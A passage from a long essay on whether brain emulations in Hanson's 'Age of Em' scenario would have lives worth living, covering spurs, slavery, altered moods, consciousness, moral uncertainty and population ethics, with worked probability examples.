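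Employers would also choose whom to copy. Hanson expects emulations to be about as elite as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and unusually conscientious, agreeable and low in neuroticism. He expects most to be at least fifty in subjective years, and people to be calmer and more trusting at that age. People low in neuroticism tend to report being happier, which supports a higher estimate of emulations' wellbeing, but eagerness to work is weaker evidence of enjoyment than it looks.

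Hours are harder to assess, because competition gives employers a reason to allow some rest but not much. In a *Book Review* on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quotes Hanson's figures for mental fatigue. Work reduces performance by about 0.1 per cent a minute, and rest restores it at about 1 per cent a minute. If b is the share of the working day spent on breaks, the losses and gains balance when

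0.1(1 − b) = 1 × b,

so b is 1/11. Even an employer who cared only about output would therefore allow a little over an hour of breaks in a twelve-hour day.

Copying weakens this reason for rest. A spur that works for an hour without stopping performs 6 per cent worse by the end, an average loss of 3 per cent over the hour. The employer can then end it and start a fresh copy, which loses less work than spending 9 per cent of the day on breaks. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, although the employer loses whatever the spurs learned from the task.

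Alexander describes a stranger arrangement in which one emulation, which he calls the trunk, goes on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of almost constant holiday and starts its shift cheerful. Yet 1,000 of the 1,001 subjective days lived in each round are working days. If asked to rate their lives as a whole, the copies might sincerely give high scores based mostly on days the trunk had lived.

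Early emulations could be worse off than any of these workers. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a press summary of a paper by Sandberg, lists among the open problems how researchers would know that an emulation was accurate, whether it could suffer, and how to guarantee it a good quality of life. A model that reproduced pain well but relief from pain badly might suffer without being able to report it. Such failures would be a tiny share of trillions of lives if they stopped once the technology worked. But they might continue, because researchers could, as Alexander points out, test changes to the mind on thousands of copies and reload any that died.

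### Slavery and pain as an incentive

Hanson thinks slavery is possible but would be uncommon, mainly because low wages would leave little profit in it. Suppose hardware and energy cost $8,000 a year and the market wage is $8,400. An owner who pays an emulation nothing beyond those costs saves only $400 a year. But this argument depends on wages being very close to subsistence. At the top of Hanson's range, four times the cost of hardware, the wage would be $32,000 and the owner would save $24,000.

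He also argues that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and that today's slaves are not known for being productive. He relies on computer security to address theft, and in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he mentions operating systems whose core can be proved secure. Such systems would make theft harder, but they wouldn't protect an emulation from someone with lawful access to its file.

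Caplan disagrees about both slavery and pain. In a June 2016 reply on Econlib, he argues that employers today avoid using pain because their workers would quit, but an emulation might be unable to quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did complex and creative work quickly in fear of execution. He says past slave-owners offered rewards as well as punishments because they couldn't tell how much each slave could do, so harsh quotas led to many useless punishments. Owners would know far more about an emulation, he adds, because they could compare it with its copies.

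Hanson answers that the best analogy for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that these people aren't motivated by threats of pain. Caplan thinks threats would make even them more productive if they could not leave. Hanson's view has more support for work that requires initiative or persuasion, since he draws on a large literature about motivation, while Caplan relies on a few striking cases. But Caplan is right that the literature mostly concerns workers who are free to quit, so it isn't evidence about how a thief would treat a stolen emulation.

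The history of slavery is another reason for concern about stolen copies. *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's review of the subject, notes that owners with a short-term outlook often worked their slaves to death. Buying a replacement cost an owner money, but a thief could replace a ruined copy from the file and pay only for the hardware.

Caplan's other prediction about slaves implies that torture is less likely. In a July 2016 post, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable than rebellious ones because owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. He expects owners to copy humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If he is right, owners would seldom need to threaten most enslaved emulations. Their lives could still be bad on an objective-list account, which counts the loss of liberty, but a forecaster using the hedonic account could not assume they were miserable.

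### Alexander's objection about altered minds

Alexander expects employers to change the human minds that emulations start with. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An emulation has no body to damage, and its owner can restore it from a backup. Engineers could also limit the effect to certain parts of the brain. Alexander worries that workers would lose both their leisure and the ability to let their minds drift, because an employer would increase the dose if an emulation drafting contracts began to wonder about philosophy.

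Alexander is even more worried about "wireheading", the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. Emulations who controlled their own reward centres would not need leisure to feel good. Employers who controlled them could make a worker want nothing except the task in front of it. Alexander considers this condition more abject than slavery. He thinks Hanson's scenario makes it likely, because regulation is light and, if 99 per cent of people were horrified, employers could copy the remaining 1 per cent.

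In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that this underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. He argues that breaks help even well-motivated people work, and that a wandering mind finds hidden problems and opportunities. People who focus only on their immediate tasks often lose out to those who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex help to form relationships. Hanson adds that Alexander, who had a demanding job and wrote long essays in his spare time, was the sort of person an emulation economy would copy more or less unchanged. He also expects engineers to understand brains too poorly to make more than a limited set of useful changes.

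Hanson makes a similar argument about fun in *Play Will Persist*. Foragers, farmers and most kinds of animal lived close to subsistence, yet play is common among them and evolved several times. Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily energy on it, and in one set of observations 22 of the 26 seal pups that sea lions killed had been playing just before the attack. Behaviour that persists despite using so much energy and being so dangerous must be useful. Hanson suggests that play teaches skills, reveals new ways of doing things, builds trust and lets people say indirectly what they would rather not say outright, and that emulations would still need all of these.

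Readers of Overcoming Bias raised two good objections. The first was that foragers and many animals have spare time because extra hunting would gain them nothing and deplete the land, whereas an emulation could nearly always sell another hour of work. The second was that adult animals play much less than young ones, which suggests that play is mainly for learning. Hanson replied that humans keep youthful traits, including play, throughout life.

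Even if he is right, he has shown only that play benefits a mind that goes on to use what it learns, which a spur that ends within an hour never does. An economy could therefore keep play for the emulations that continue and give none to spurs, who would be the majority. He also limits his claim to the early part of the era. In *Work, Play Extremes*, he says he fears a world of mostly play more than a world of mostly work, because people absorbed in pleasure might not build for the future. That concern is about what a society achieves and has little bearing on how its members feel.

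Altering emulated people could also greatly improve their lives. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they think uploaded humans could have some of the traits this requires. Alexander concedes that generous use of wireheading would at least fill his scenario with pleasure. Whether this pleasure would make the workers' lives good depends on the account of welfare, as with the earlier emulation that an engineer altered to enjoy everything.

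### Whether competition favours enjoyable work

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) criticised the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value. Humour, love, art and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but he saw no strong reason to think that they always will. In the future, the fittest way of life might be constant, repetitive drudgery that improves "the eighth decimal" of some measure of output.

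He considered the hope that play and display would survive because they show qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail does, but gave three reasons to doubt it. First, many such displays in nature are for attracting mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, auditors might inspect a mind directly, as lenders today look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. Third, some displays that take a lot of effort have little value in themselves, so future signals might be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

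Ten years later, in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considered how emulated workers would feel. He argued that we should not infer their mood from their surroundings, because the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery would make it easy to adjust. In a lightly regulated economy, the owners of capital would set the workers' mood to whatever earned the owners the most.

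Suppose a worker produces 100 units an hour in a pleasant mood of +2 and 101 units in an anxious mood of −1. A competitive owner would consider only output and choose the anxious mood, so a 1 per cent gain would make every working hour of every such worker unpleasant. If the outputs were reversed, the same owner would choose the pleasant mood, and every working hour would be pleasant.

Most people today report being fairly happy, and Bostrom accepts this as some evidence that moderate happiness is useful. But it was useful to hunter-gatherers, perhaps for a reason that no longer applies. Cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular by signalling good health and social standing. If so, humans are now happier than they need to be to work efficiently, and owners of emulations could profit by making them less happy. Joyful people might also be more prone to flights of fancy, which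 many employers would not want.

Bostrom raises the possibility, without predicting it, that emulated work might be like walking on a steep treadmill with 49 years to go before the next break, which will also be the worker's death. He thinks it just as possible that joyful eagerness is the most productive state in most jobs, in which case the era of emulations could be close to paradise.

How far we can rely on human evidence depends on how much engineers can alter emulations. As long as they can do little more than copy people, studies of human workers are good evidence about emulations in similar jobs. Once they can easily set moods, those studies are mainly evidence about which moods are productive, and nobody has measured that for minds whose moods can be set at will. A forecaster should have a separate and much wider range of estimates for altered minds. Hanson and Bostrom disagree mainly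 about how soon engineers would be able to make such changes.

### Whether ending a copy harms it

On a hedonic account, ending an emulation painlessly adds no bad experience to its life and harms it only by depriving it of good experience. If it would have had six more hours at +1 each, ending it lowers its lifetime total of well-being by 6, but if those hours would have been at −1 each, ending it raises the total by 6. The owner would usually run another copy on the same hardware, so the total amount of experience need not fall.

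Whether an emulation's life is good on balance can depend on when it ends. Suppose an emulation works for ten hours at −1 per hour and then has six hours of leisure at +2 per hour. Its day totals −10 + 12 = +2. A spur that does the same work but ends before the leisure starts totals −10. Nothing bad happens to it at the end, but it misses the leisure that would have made up for the work. If each instance counts as a separate life, most lives in an economy that runs this way could therefore fall below the neutral level.

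On a preference account, ending a copy harms it if it wanted to go on. Hanson expects spurs to regard their end as mere forgetting. If a spur does, and cares only that its work reaches the original, then ending it does no harm on this account. But it may change its mind when it finds that it is the copy. Ending it would then harm it even if the original had agreed, because the wish to continue is the spur's own. Such changes of mind might be rare, since selection favours people who are relaxed about being deleted.

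On an objective-list account, the harm of ending a spur depends on what survives. If the original keeps the friendships and receives the finished work, the life they share loses little. But some spurs would leave almost nothing behind. Hanson describes putting two spurs in a "safe" that returns only one bit of information, so that one emulation can show another that it would agree if it knew a secret. Whatever the spurs learned about the secret or each other disappears. If they were separate people, each also lost all the knowledge and friendships it could have had in the future.

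Storing a copy differs from deleting it on all of these accounts, because someone might restart it and give it the time it missed. That chance is worth having only if the restarted life would be good. Bostrom suggests providing a way to end one's life if it becomes permanently worse than death, and Hanson expects most emulations to have a right to suicide. A stolen emulation could not count on either, since the thief could restart it from a backup after it had ended its life.

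### The functional argument for consciousness

The discussion of pleasure and misery so far assumes that emulations are conscious, meaning that being one feels like something. The usual argument for this is that a faithful emulation reproduces the causes and effects inside a brain. If experience depends on that organisation and not on what the brain is made of, the emulation feels what its original would feel. Hanson gives a similarly functional account in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, where he says an emulation takes over the signal-processing function of a brain, much as other artificial devices take over the functions of other organs.

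The philosopher David Chalmers supports the second premise with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If chips could not support experience, the person's experience would either vanish suddenly when one neuron was replaced or fade slowly while the person went on sincerely saying that everything looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that the experience would probably stay the same.

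John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man in a room who follows English instructions for arranging Chinese characters. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands no Chinese. Searle then changed the example so that the man operates water pipes arranged like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain, and argued that there is still no understanding. Just as a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, a simulated brain may lack whatever in real brains produces a mind.

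Defenders of the functional argument reply that the whole system could understand Chinese even though the man, who is only one part of it, does not. They also say that Searle assumes what he has to prove when he makes the comparison with rain. Simulated rain is not wet, but a simulated calculation is a real calculation, and the dispute is about whether experience is more like rain or calculation. Searle accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain would have a mind, but he never identified those powers, so engineers can learn little from his view about what to build.

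According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts, acting together, constrain their own past and future states more than they would separately. The theory applies this measure to the hardware, whatever program is running. In an ordinary digital computer, each component affects only a few others at a time. Tononi and Christof Koch therefore concluded in 2015 that a computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and experience almost nothing. Chips physically wired like a brain might experience more.

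This conclusion is compatible with Chalmers's experiment, in which a chip replaces each neuron and the physical connections stay in place. An emulation on a conventional computer would not keep those connections. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates that does nothing useful would be more conscious than a human. Tononi accepted this result, while many critics took it as a reason to reject the theory.

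Ordinary physics does not settle whether emulations would feel anything, because those who think they would and those who think they would not expect the same signals and the same behaviour. We could learn little by asking an emulation, since a faithful emulation of someone who believes they are conscious would say that it was conscious whether or not it felt anything.

### What philosophers think

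The 2020 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and Chalmers ran among professional philosophers, had several relevant questions.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| "Other minds (for which groups are some members conscious?)" | About 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards including "future AI systems", and about 3 per cent "current AI systems" |
| "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" | About 28 per cent survival, 54 per cent death |
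| "Consciousness: dualism, eliminativism, functionalism, identity theory, or panpsychism?" | About 33 per cent functionalism, the most popular answer |

None of these questions is about whether an emulation would feel anything. The second is the closest, but it is about personal identity, and someone could think that uploading kills the original and creates a new, fully conscious person. The first is only about whether some future AI would be conscious, and most future AI would not be a copy of a brain. Some philosophers who are not functionalists also think emulations would be conscious. Chalmers, for example, rejects the view that physical facts fully explain experience, but thinks experience follows functional organisation.

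The answers show that philosophers don't agree enough to justify a credence near 0 or 1. But the percentages are shares of respondents, so a forecaster can't use any of them as the probability that emulations are conscious.

### Welfare without feeling

If emulations feel nothing, none of their moments are pleasant or unpleasant. On a hedonic account they have no welfare, so however cheerful they sound, their lives are neither worth living nor worth avoiding. If a thief tortured copies, they would behave as if they were in agony but would not suffer.

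On some preference accounts, an emulation's life could go well for it even if it felt nothing. If wanting something means planning for it, choosing it and defending the choice on reflection, an unfeeling emulation could want to finish a song and succeed. A theorist who counts such wishes has to explain why a chess program's pursuit of checkmate doesn't also count. One answer is that the emulation, unlike the program, can consider its life as a whole and endorse it. Other preference theorists count only the wishes of beings that have experiences, so they agree with the hedonist that an unfeeling emulation has no welfare.

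Consciousness could also disappear later. Bostrom suggested in 2004 that uploads might outsource their mental abilities, paying one firm for arithmetic and another for conversation, until no complete human-like mind remained. Competition would gradually squeeze out those who kept their whole minds. The result might be a rich and complex society with nobody in it to benefit. A commenter on Econlib thought engineers would remove self-awareness, but Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while leaving the rest working.

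### Caplan and Hanson on whether emulations count

Hanson reports that Caplan doubts robots can be conscious. Caplan thinks most people share his attitude. In another Econlib post from 2016, he predicts that neither most humans nor the law would see emulations as human, so most emulations would effectively be slaves. He expects people to treat them more like video game characters than like animals. This could happen even if emulations felt everything, though if Caplan is also right that they feel nothing, their slavery would cause no suffering.

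He complained that *The Age of Em* says very little about biological humans, a choice he thinks makes sense only if emulations are literally conscious. To bring out Hanson's values, he asked Hanson on Econlib in June 2016 to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson protested that he was an expert on facts, not values, but then gave the Earth as it is a 2, the age of emulations as the book describes it a 5, and the same age a 4.9 if it ended in human extinction within one calendar year.

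Caplan found the last figure appalling. He replied in another post that human extinction would be the worst thing ever to happen, and that an infinite population of emulations would not make up for it. Hanson answered that such horror made sense only to someone who thought minds must be made of atoms with exactly eight protons (oxygen). This is a fair challenge to anyone who cares about the material for its own sake, but it does not address the reasons Searle and Tononi have for thinking that a system's physical make-up affects whether it feels anything.

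Hanson also denied that he was indifferent to extinction, arguing that a drop from 5 to 4.9 is an enormous harm if the whole future is enormously valuable. His ratings covered that whole future. He took the first question to mean humanity continuing without any AI until it died out naturally, and he rated the age of emulations higher partly because it would have a decent chance of leading to something else. The 5 therefore doesn't measure how good he thinks the emulations' own lives would be.

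## Combining the parts into one estimate

A forecaster can give a credence for each of these uncertainties and combine them using the ordinary rules of probability. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so every credence and welfare level below is illustrative unless it comes from a named source. They are also conditional on a population on Hanson's scale existing. If the chance of that is 0.05, and the credence that the lives in it would be worth living is 0.48, then the probability that such a population exists and has lives worth living is 0.024.

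### The same lives on two accounts of welfare

On a hedonic account, the calculation starts with consciousness. Suppose the forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that emulations feel anything, and a credence of 0.6 that their lives would be good on balance if they did. If we treat all the lives as alike for the moment, the probabilities are:

- 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 that the lives are worth living;
- 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 that they are worse than a life with no welfare;
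- 0.20 that they have no welfare at all.

Subtracting 0.48 from 1 overstates the chance that the lives are bad, because more than a third of the remaining 0.52 is the chance that emulations feel nothing and so cannot suffer.

On a preference account, an emulation that feels nothing might still have wishes that count. If the chance of that is 0.5, the chance that emulations have any welfare is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Selection favours people who love life, so let the chance that emulations with welfare would prefer their lives to a life with no welfare be 0.85.

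| | Hedonic account | Preference account | Equal blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth living | 0.48 | 0.765 | 0.62 |
| Worse than no welfare | 0.32 | 0.135 | 0.23 |
| No welfare | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The blended figure of 0.62 is a legitimate credence for someone who finds the two accounts equally plausible. But they would also reach 0.62 if both accounts gave that figure, or if one gave 0.24 and the other gave 1. In the first case, only better evidence about emulations would help, while in the second, the answer depends almost entirely on what welfare is. A reader who sees only the blended figure cannot tell which case applies.

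The probability that the lives are good on both accounts is at most 0.48, the lower of the two columns' figures, and at least 0.48 + 0.765 − 1 = 0.245.

### Deciding under moral uncertainty

Credences are enough to state a belief about emulated lives, but a government deciding whether to allow mass copying would also need to know how much is at stake on each account. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) compares several rules for such decisions.

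The simplest approach, My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. Its results depend on how we divide up the theories. Someone with a credence of 0.55 in hedonism and 0.45 in a preference account would follow hedonism. They might then notice that their hedonism covered two versions, with a credence of 0.30 in one about how pleasures feel and 0.25 in one about which experiences people want. They would now have to switch to the preference account, even though they had changed only how they label their views.

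My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing the act most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. But it ignores how bad the act would be if it turned out to be wrong. Suppose creating an emulation has a value of +2 on a theory with credence 0.6 and −10 on a theory with credence 0.4. Creating it is probably right, but the expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore prefer to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is its average value across theories, weighted by credence.

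The same reasoning applies to a person's own welfare. Suppose Charlie is fairly sure of hedonism but gives some credence to an objective list theory. He could enter an experience machine, where his life would be only slightly more pleasant than it is now and would lack real friendship and achievement. By this reasoning, he should refuse even if hedonism is in fact true, because he would be risking a lot for a small gain.

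MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that moral doubts can be treated like doubts about facts, even though moral truths do not vary by chance. Mathematical truths do not vary by chance either, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is a 7. They also give the case of Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons and does not know whether her doubt is about chickens' minds or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. People who doubt that emulations have welfare are often in Sophie's position, because they may be unsure both what happens inside an emulation and what welfare requires.

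A more serious difficulty is that averaging across theories requires a common unit. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that the choice of unit can reverse the result. Population A has four people with a welfare of 50 each, and population B has sixteen with 25 each. B's total is higher by 200, and its average is lower by 25. With a credence of one half in judging by totals and one half in judging by averages, B comes out ahead by 100 − 12.5 = 87.5. But nothing in the theory that judges by averages fixes the size of its unit. If we multiply all its values by a million, it still ranks populations in the same order, but A now comes out ahead by about 12.5 million.

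Greaves and Ord describe three ways to set the units:

- We can look for cases on which both theories agree and match their values there. Hedonic and preference accounts might agree about an hour of pleasure that someone wants for its own sake, so we could give that hour the same value on both.
- We can use only the structure of each theory, for instance by making the gap between the best and worst options equal on both. This fails if a theory sets no limit on how good or bad things can get, and some philosophers equalise the variance of the values instead.
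- We can suppose that there is a universal scale of value, and that theories which rank everything alike may still differ in how much they say is at stake. We then need credences in the different versions.

If none of these works, we could hold a vote among moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposes a principle of "Proportional Say", which makes a theory's influence depend only on our credence in it, not on the scale of its values. When there are only two options, a simple vote weighted by credence gives the same result as My Favourite Option, so it also ignores the stakes.

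Taking the stakes into account can let a very unlikely theory determine the decision. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting robot that must choose between two rooms. A utilitarian theory, with credence 0.99, values the left room at −1 and the right at −2. A theory of absolute duties, with credence 0.01, values them at −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right, even though the vast majority of its stakeholders favour the utilitarian theory. Crisp's suggestion that no amount of pleasure could outweigh an hour of torture could have the same effect on a decision about emulations, even for someone who thought it very unlikely to be true.

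Szabo and his co-authors suggest discarding the most extreme valuations before averaging, or using the credence-weighted median. They prove that the median never lets a low-credence theory dominate in this way. But with only two theories, at credences of 0.51 and 0.49, the median matches the first theory's valuation no matter how much is at stake under the second. Nobody has found a rule that gives weight to high stakes but never lets an improbable theory dominate because its stakes are enormous.

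### Why a trillion lives are no safer than a thousand

The calculation so far treated all emulated lives as alike, but some would go better than others. Differences in individual luck would cancel out across a population of trillions. The estimate of the average life could still be wrong, because an error about the conditions everyone shares would not cancel out.

Let the welfare of emulation i be

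wᵢ = M + eᵢ,

where M is the shared mean, which depends on matters such as how owners set moods and where the neutral level lies, and eᵢ is that emulation's own good or bad luck. Assume that emulations feel. The forecaster does not know M, but expects it to be 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. Individual luck has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3, and is independent from one life to the next. The average welfare of n lives then has an expectation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 9/n). If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the results are as follows.

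| Number of lives | Standard deviation of their average | Chance that the average is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Averaging over a thousand lives instead of one removes nearly all the uncertainty due to luck, and averaging over a trillion changes almost nothing further. A forecaster who wrongly attributed all the uncertainty to individual luck would divide the standard deviation of 3.16 by the square root of 1,000 and get 0.1. The forecaster would then put the probability of an average below zero at one in 3.5 million, when it is actually 31%.

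In this example, the correlation between any two lives in the forecaster's beliefs is only 0.1, but the average of a trillion such lives is as uncertain as the average of ten uncorrelated lives. A large population would provide real safety only if the correlation were extremely small.

Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of about a thousand people. Copies of one person share a temperament, so differences in temperament average out over a thousand originals rather than a trillion copies. If temperament has a standard deviation of 2 and the thousand lineages are equally large, this barely changes the estimate. If ten equally large lineages account for nearly all emulations, the standard deviation of the average rises to about 1.18, and the chance that the average is positive falls to 0.66.

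A million interviews would not correct a bias that all the emulations share, such as a habit of forgetting bad days. The forecaster might learn more by testing ten emulations with a measure that the habit cannot affect.

A larger population does raise the stakes. In the example, the average has a one-in-ten chance of being below about −0.78. That would mean a total of −780 or worse for a thousand lives, and −780 billion or worse for a trillion.

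### Most lives and the total

Even if the forecaster knew every emulation's welfare, "most of their lives are worth living" and "their total welfare is positive" could have different answers. If 95 per cent of lives have a welfare of +1 and 5 per cent have −30, the average is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−30) = −0.55.

Among a trillion emulations, 950 billion would have lives worth living, but total welfare would be −550 billion. Average welfare can also be positive when most lives are not worth living. If 60 per cent of lives are at −1 and 40 per cent are at +10, the average is +3.4.

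The worst lives therefore deserve attention out of proportion to their number. If stolen copies live at −30 and everyone else at +1, the total turns negative once stolen copies make up more than one life in 31, or about 3.2 per cent. A survey of ordinary workers would miss the stolen copies. In a bell-curve population with an average of +0.5 and a standard deviation of 3, the total is positive, but about 43 per cent of lives are below the neutral level.

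Counting the lives worth living requires knowing only whether each life's welfare is positive, but adding up their welfare requires a common scale. Such a scale is hardest to find if welfare depends on satisfying preferences. Shulman and Bostrom discuss giving each agent equal say, but object that a digital thermostat might then get the same weight as a complex mind. Unaltered copies of one person are easier to compare, because they start with the same psychology.

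Adding up lives also assumes that identical lives are worth as much as different ones, which someone could deny even if each copy has its own experience. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks us to imagine choosing between emulating one life many times and emulating the same number of different people. He rules out any effect on the outside world, so that only the value of the lives matters. Emulating one person repeatedly would probably be cheaper, since engineers would need only one scan. If identical lives are worth as much as different ones, we should choose the cheaper option.

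### What goes wrong when we multiply best guesses

Multiplying together a single best guess for each input can be badly misleading when the inputs are very uncertain. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows why, using the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations when there are so many stars.

In the simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45 per cent of the time. A few low factors can make the product tiny, and using only best guesses leaves out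 that possibility.

With ranges based on current science, the average number of civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. The average is so high because the galaxy is very crowded in a small share of cases. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) estimate how likely we are to have received a signal by now. Across a wide range of inputs, their median probability is below 0.42. If they assume that life on habitable planets typically takes about 4.5 billion years to reach our stage, as it did on Earth, the median falls below 0.06. Because this assumption applies to all planets at once, it makes a large difference however many planets there are.

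The computation that an emulation needs is similarly uncertain. In the earlier example of a terawatt and 10¹² operations per joule, suppose the requirement is between 10¹⁵ and 10²² operations a second, with each tenfold range equally likely. The median number of emulations at human speed is then about 316,000. The average is 62 million, but there is only a 17 per cent chance that the true number is higher than that. Dividing the available computation by the average requirement instead gives 1,600. A careless reader could take any of these three numbers as the only central estimate.

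Small chances of huge populations can have an even stronger effect. Newberry's figures are about 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth and 10²⁷ in the solar system. Someone who uses these figures and gives settlement of the solar system a one-in-10,000 chance should expect 10²³ lives on average, while being almost certain that the true number is about 10¹⁴, a billionth of that.

Multiplying the average population by the average welfare level can give a total with the wrong sign if the two are related. Suppose light regulation would produce a trillion emulations with a welfare level of −0.5 each, strict regulation would produce ten billion at +1.5 each, and both are equally likely. The expected population is 505 billion and the expected welfare level is +0.5, so multiplying them gives about +250 billion. But the total is −500 billion in the first case and +15 billion in the second, so the expected total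 is about −240 billion. A forecaster should calculate the total for each scenario before averaging.

### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis shows how far the answer moves when an input changes. For the hedonic account, we can use the model of shared uncertainty in place of the bare credence of 0.6. If c is the credence that emulations feel, μ the expected shared mean, z the neutral level and s the standard deviation of the shared mean, the chance that average welfare is above neutral in a large population is

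p = c × Φ((μ − z)/s),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. With c = 0.8, μ = 0.5, z = 0 and s = 1, p is 0.55. For a trillion lives, the expected total is 0.8 × 0.5 trillion, or 400 billion. The table changes one input at a time, over ranges that are again illustrative.

| Input | Range | Chance that the average is above neutral | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral level | +1 to −1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −400 billion to +1.2 trillion |
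| Credence that emulations feel | 0.3 to 0.95 | 0.21 to 0.66 | 150 to 475 billion |
| Expected shared mean | 0 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0 to 800 billion |
| Spread of the shared mean | 2 to 0.5 | 0.48 to 0.67 | 400 billion throughout |
| Number of lives | A thousand to a trillion | 0.55 throughout | 400 to 400 billion |
| Spread of individual luck | 1 to 10 | 0.55 throughout | 400 billion throughout |

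The neutral level affects the probability more than any other input, and it is the only input whose range changes the sign of the expected total. The number of lives has almost no effect on the probability, though it multiplies the expected total by a billion. A better population forecast would therefore greatly improve estimates of how much is at stake, but it would barely help determine whether the lives are good.

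The ranking depends on the range used for each input. If the credence in consciousness could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95, that input would move to the top. Changing one input at a time can also hide the effects of combinations. Sandberg and his co-authors set every factor except the origin of life to its most optimistic value and still found a 41 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. If we do the same here, setting every input in the table except the neutral level to its most favourable value and the neutral level to +1, the chance that the average is above neutral is still only 0.475.

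### Whether the population makes the world better

Knowing exactly how welfare is distributed is not enough to decide whether adding these people would be good. That also depends on a population axiology, a theory that ranks populations as better or worse. One example is a trillion emulations, 90 per cent of them at +2 and 10 per cent at −5, valued in three ways.

| View | Value of a life with welfare w | Value of the population |
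|---|---|---|
| Total | w | +1.3 trillion |
| Critical-level, with the level at 1.5 | w − 1.5 | −0.2 trillion |
| Suffering-weighted, by a factor of 4 | w if positive, 4w if negative | −0.2 trillion |

As Thornley explains, critical-level views subtract a constant from each person's welfare before adding up the total. A life can then be good for the person living it and still make the world worse. Suffering-weighted views give extra weight to bad lives. The two views agree here, but reform would affect their estimates differently. If better security raised the worst-off tenth from −5 to −1, the value would rise to +0.2 trillion on the critical-level view and +1.4 trillion on the suffering-weighted one.

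The best-known problem for the total view involves lives just above neutral. Eight billion people at +10 have a total welfare of 80 billion, while a trillion emulations at +0.1 have a total of 100 billion. The total view implies that the second world is better, and that for any world of very happy people there is a better one where every life is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. It matters in practice if Hanson's wage argument is right, because competition could then push most lives close to neutral. Hanson was defending a mere addition, which means adding lives worth living without affecting anyone else, so he needs the repugnant conclusion only to prefer his world to Armstrong's smaller and happier one.

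Some exchange of quality for quantity seems reasonable. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, notes that almost everyone would prefer our world of eight billion people to a world with one slightly happier person. It is harder to decide how much quality to give up. A critical level of 1.5 avoids the repugnant conclusion, since a trillion lives at +0.1 then have a value of −1.4 trillion. But it implies that adding 100 billion people at −3 (a value of −450 billion) is better than adding a trillion people at +1 (a value of −500 billion). Most people find it hard to accept that creating miserable people could be better than creating people whose lives are worth living.

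Giving suffering extra weight does not avoid the repugnant conclusion if the lives at +0.1 consist of mild pleasures. It can do so if those lives also contain pain and we weight moments within a life instead of whole lives. For example, a life with 10 units of pleasure and 9.9 of pain has a net welfare of +0.1, but if pain counts four times as much, the total is 10 − 39.6 = −29.6. Someone who weights suffering this way needs a forecast that reports pleasure and pain separately, not just net welfare.

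*Population axiology* (Greaves, 2017) reviews theorems showing that no axiology can satisfy every intuition that seems compelling, so choosing an axiology means deciding which intuition to give up. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022) likewise notes that formal arguments have shown that avoiding the repugnant conclusion has drawbacks.

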